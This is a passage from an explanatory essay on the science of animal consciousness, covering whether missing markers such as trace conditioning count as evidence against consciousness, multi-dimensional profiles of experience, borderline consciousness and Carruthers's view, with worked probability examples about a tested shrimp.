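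Now suppose she learns that all 200 animals have hippocampal damage like the patients', and that only 5 of the conscious ones and 2 of the others can still do trace conditioning. Failure then leaves the probability that an animal is conscious at 49 per cent, because damaged memory would explain the failure either way. Failure would be strong evidence against consciousness only if nearly every conscious animal had the ability. If 95 of the 100 conscious animals and 30 of the others had it, an animal without it would have a 7 per cent chance of being conscious.

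In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding describes two opposing views of such cases. On what Branding calls the symmetry view, an animal that lacks enough of the markers is probably not conscious. Birch's group takes this position in a 2022 review of crabs and their relatives, provided that high-quality research has shown the markers to be absent. On the asymmetry view, which the philosopher Kristin Andrews has defended, missing markers are not evidence either way. Branding compares markers to a metal detector that responds to gold but not to titanium, so its silence does not rule out metal in the ground.

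But a silent detector does make metal a little less likely, because it makes gold less likely. The same is true of every marker. If M stands for having the marker and C for being conscious, then

P(C) = P(C | M) × P(M) + P(C | not M) × P(not M).

The probability that a species is conscious, before anyone tests for a marker, is a weighted average of the probabilities after finding the marker and after failing to find it. If finding the marker raises the probability, failing to find it must therefore lower it, but the drop can be tiny. Suppose the probability starts at 50 per cent, and that one conscious species in 100 can describe its experiences and no non-conscious species can. Finding that a species can do this proves it is conscious, but finding that it can't lowers the probability only to 49.7 per cent. Andrews is therefore nearly right about markers that few conscious animals have, and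 Birch's group is right about markers that almost all of them have, but nobody knows which kind trace conditioning is.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that an animal lacks an ability because they have not found it. According to Branding, Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt concluded in 2016 that roundworms are not conscious, partly because the worms did not appear to trade one need off against another. Yet Irvine objects to trade-off tests on the grounds that roundworms do make such trade-offs.

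### Levels, dimensions and profiles

Doctors often place patients on a single scale of consciousness that runs from coma to full wakefulness. In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that conscious states differ in too many ways for one scale, and proposed comparing them along several dimensions. For example, someone having a vivid dream may experience more than a patient waking from an anaesthetic but respond to less. Some of the dimensions concern what a person experiences, and others concern her ability to use that experience to reason, remember and act. A sedated patient could score lower on the second group because she can no longer think clearly, even if her experience is just as rich.

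Birch, Schnell and Clayton, in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), extend this criticism to comparisons between species. They think that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense", and propose five dimensions instead. For each one, a good score might reflect something other than experience:

| Dimension | What varies | Example of a test | What else could explain success |
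|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | The detail an animal experiences through a given sense | Telling very similar stimuli apart | Precise unconscious perception |
| Evaluative richness | How finely good and bad feelings vary | Enduring more cold for a sweeter drink | Weighing costs and benefits without feeling |
| Unity | Whether the animal has one perspective or several | Doing with one eye what it learned with the other | A connection between two unconscious processes |
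| Temporality | How far experience is joined up over time | Storing food in a room where there will be no breakfast | Unconscious memory and planning |
| Selfhood | Awareness of oneself as distinct from the world | Using a mirror to find a mark on one's own body | Matching seen movements to felt ones |

A poor score is ambiguous too. Most pigeons cannot do a task with one eye if they learned it with the upper or outer part of the other eye's view. This might mean that a pigeon has two separate perspectives, or that it has one perspective and an unconscious gap in its memory.

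Birch and colleagues list trace conditioning and reversal learning among the tests for perceptual richness, and combining information from different senses among the tests for unity. Trace conditioning alone does not measure richness, because an animal could do it equally well with a blurred experience or a sharp one. A researcher could use it to measure richness by showing the animal two colours, one of which is followed by food after a gap, and making the colours more alike until the animal could no longer learn which one predicted food. If the animal could still learn this in delay conditioning, where there is no gap, it might be perceiving more detail than it consciously experienced.

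Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, treat which animals are conscious and how their experiences differ as separate questions. They compare experiences along ten dimensions, each with its own tests, and distinguish strong from weak indicators that an animal is conscious. This is an improvement because a profile describes an animal's experience only if the animal is conscious.

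Some of Dung and Newen's indicators concern how an animal processes information, such as by learning, reasoning or abstraction, and these are the hardest to distinguish from intelligence. A chess program reasons well about chess, but we can't infer from this what its experience is like. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), Dung and Newen argue that consciousness is closely linked to complex memory and learning. If so, good learning may be evidence that an animal is conscious, but an animal that learns twice as well does not necessarily have twice as much experience. Newen regards behavioural comparison as the best method for now, because we know too little about how even human brains produce experience.

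Profiles can still matter for how people treat animals. In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, Dung (2023) examines which features of experience affect how well an animal's life can go. An animal that cannot recognise itself or plan ahead might still feel intense pain, in which case its missing abilities would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering.

### The case for borderline consciousness

A man with a little hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) describes octopuses, frogs and some patients in a vegetative state as borderline conscious in a similar sense, but leaves open whether there is an undiscovered fact about whether they are conscious. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) defends the stronger claim that some systems neither determinately have experiences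 nor determinately lack them.

Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that some cases of consciousness are indeterminate. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp boundary between conscious and non-conscious systems. Few people accept either of the first two. A sharp boundary is hard to believe in if consciousness depends on the brain, because brains change gradually, both over evolution and as an embryo grows into a child. At some point, one extra neuron or connection would have to make the difference between no experience and some.

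The digit experiment by Del Cul and colleagues does not establish a sharp boundary, even though people mostly reported seeing a digit clearly or not at all. The brain activity behind a clear report involves many neurons and takes time to build up, so it may have intermediate stages. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel suggests that information might also only half enter a workspace, or reach some of the systems that use it and not others. An abrupt change in what a person sees also does not show that the change from non-conscious to conscious animals was abrupt.

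The main objection to borderline experience is that it seems inconceivable. Even a dim or confused experience is still an experience. The philosopher David Papineau describes the common intuition that consciousness is like a light, which is either on or not. Colin McGinn and Michael Antony have each argued that we cannot make sense of a case in between. We can describe a borderline bald man by saying exactly how much hair he has, but any description of what a borderline experience is like seems to describe a definite experience.

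Schwitzgebel replies that it is unfair to demand that we imagine what a borderline state of consciousness is like. If we could, there would definitely be something it was like, so the state would not be borderline. This explains why we cannot imagine such states, but it does not show that they exist. The intuition that they do not exist is also weak evidence, because people can examine their own experience only when they are conscious enough to do so.

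Tye once held that consciousness has borderline cases, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). Tye's later book rejects such cases. It proposes that a basic kind of consciousness has always existed and that only particular conscious states appeared gradually. This avoids a sudden first experience, but brings him close to the view that everything is conscious.

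### Carruthers's view that there may be no fact

Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He accepts global workspace theory for humans, but concludes that there may be no fact about whether other animals are conscious, because nothing determines how much of the human workspace an animal needs to be conscious.

Carruthers's argument is partly about the concept of consciousness. We learn what experience is from our own case, where it seems to be either present or absent, but workspaces vary by degrees between species. He also denies that experience is a further property beyond the workspace. On this view, once a biologist has described what information a bee's brain makes available, and to which systems, there is nothing left to find out, and the question of whether the bee is "really" conscious has no answer. He adds that this should not trouble us, because we can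 still study everything the bee's mind does. Schwitzgebel's argument implies indeterminacy for only some systems and does not depend on workspace theory.

Carruthers's conclusion depends on global workspace theory. If recurrent processing theory is correct instead, it might be a fact that an animal with the right loops in its sensory brain areas is conscious, however small its workspace. Many people will also find it hard to believe that there is no fact about whether an injured dog is in pain. Carruthers can answer that the injury still makes the dog cry out, learn and try to escape, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks the pain itself is what matters.

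Chin suggests that when several overlapping categories fit the evidence equally well, scientists may decide which one "consciousness" refers to, much as biologists choose between definitions of a species. Such a choice could help researchers avoid misunderstanding one another, but it seems less suitable for deciding how to treat an animal, since a new definition would not change anything that happens to the animal.

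### Three abilities out of six

Suppose researchers test a shrimp for six abilities. It passes tests of trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and instrumental conditioning with arbitrary symbols. It fails at cross-modal learning, judging its own accuracy and overriding an automatic response.

On the uncertainty reading, the result depends on why the shrimp failed three of the tests. Suppose that each ability is present in 60 per cent of conscious animals and 30 per cent of non-conscious ones, that the abilities are otherwise unrelated, and that the shrimp had a 20 per cent chance of being conscious before the tests. The three successes alone would raise this to 67 per cent, but the three failures would lower it to 27 per cent. If all three failures had a single cause that affects conscious and non-conscious shrimps alike, such as difficulty with the testing equipment, the figure would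 stay at 67 per cent.

These figures treat the abilities as separate markers. If conscious animals nearly always had all six or none, having three would be evidence against the shrimp being conscious. Birch therefore needs the abilities to be fairly loosely correlated across species, so that a conscious animal can lack some of them, but the ones an animal does have must still disappear together when a stimulus is masked in an experiment.

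Different findings would favour each reading:

| Reading | What the shrimp's results would mean | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | It is fully conscious or not conscious at all | Either all three abilities work normally on a given trial or none does, and new tests keep moving the probability towards 0 or 1 |
| Degree | It has less experience than an animal with all six | People whose experience fades evenly, perhaps under light sedation, lose the same three abilities first |
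| Profile | It has a different kind of experience | The failures belong to one dimension, such as unity, while it does well on others |
| Borderline | There is no definite answer | Its brain shares information only partly, and a well-supported theory places that kind of sharing between conscious and non-conscious processing |

The trial-by-trial result matters because averages can hide it. If the shrimp succeeds 40 per cent of the time under a weak mask, it may be processing the stimulus fully on some trials and hardly at all on others, or partly on every trial. Partial processing on every trial would fit the degree and borderline readings better, though a weak signal could also produce it.

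The degree and profile readings also assume that the shrimp is conscious, so the findings in those rows would not by themselves show that it is. A shrimp that failed only tests of unity might have divided experience, or it might have no experience and a brain whose halves are poorly connected. The borderline reading is the hardest to establish, because a lack of evidence either way is not enough. Researchers would need to know how the shrimp's brain works and have a theory good enough to show that the mechanism itself is a borderline case of consciousness, not just that they are unsure how to classify it.
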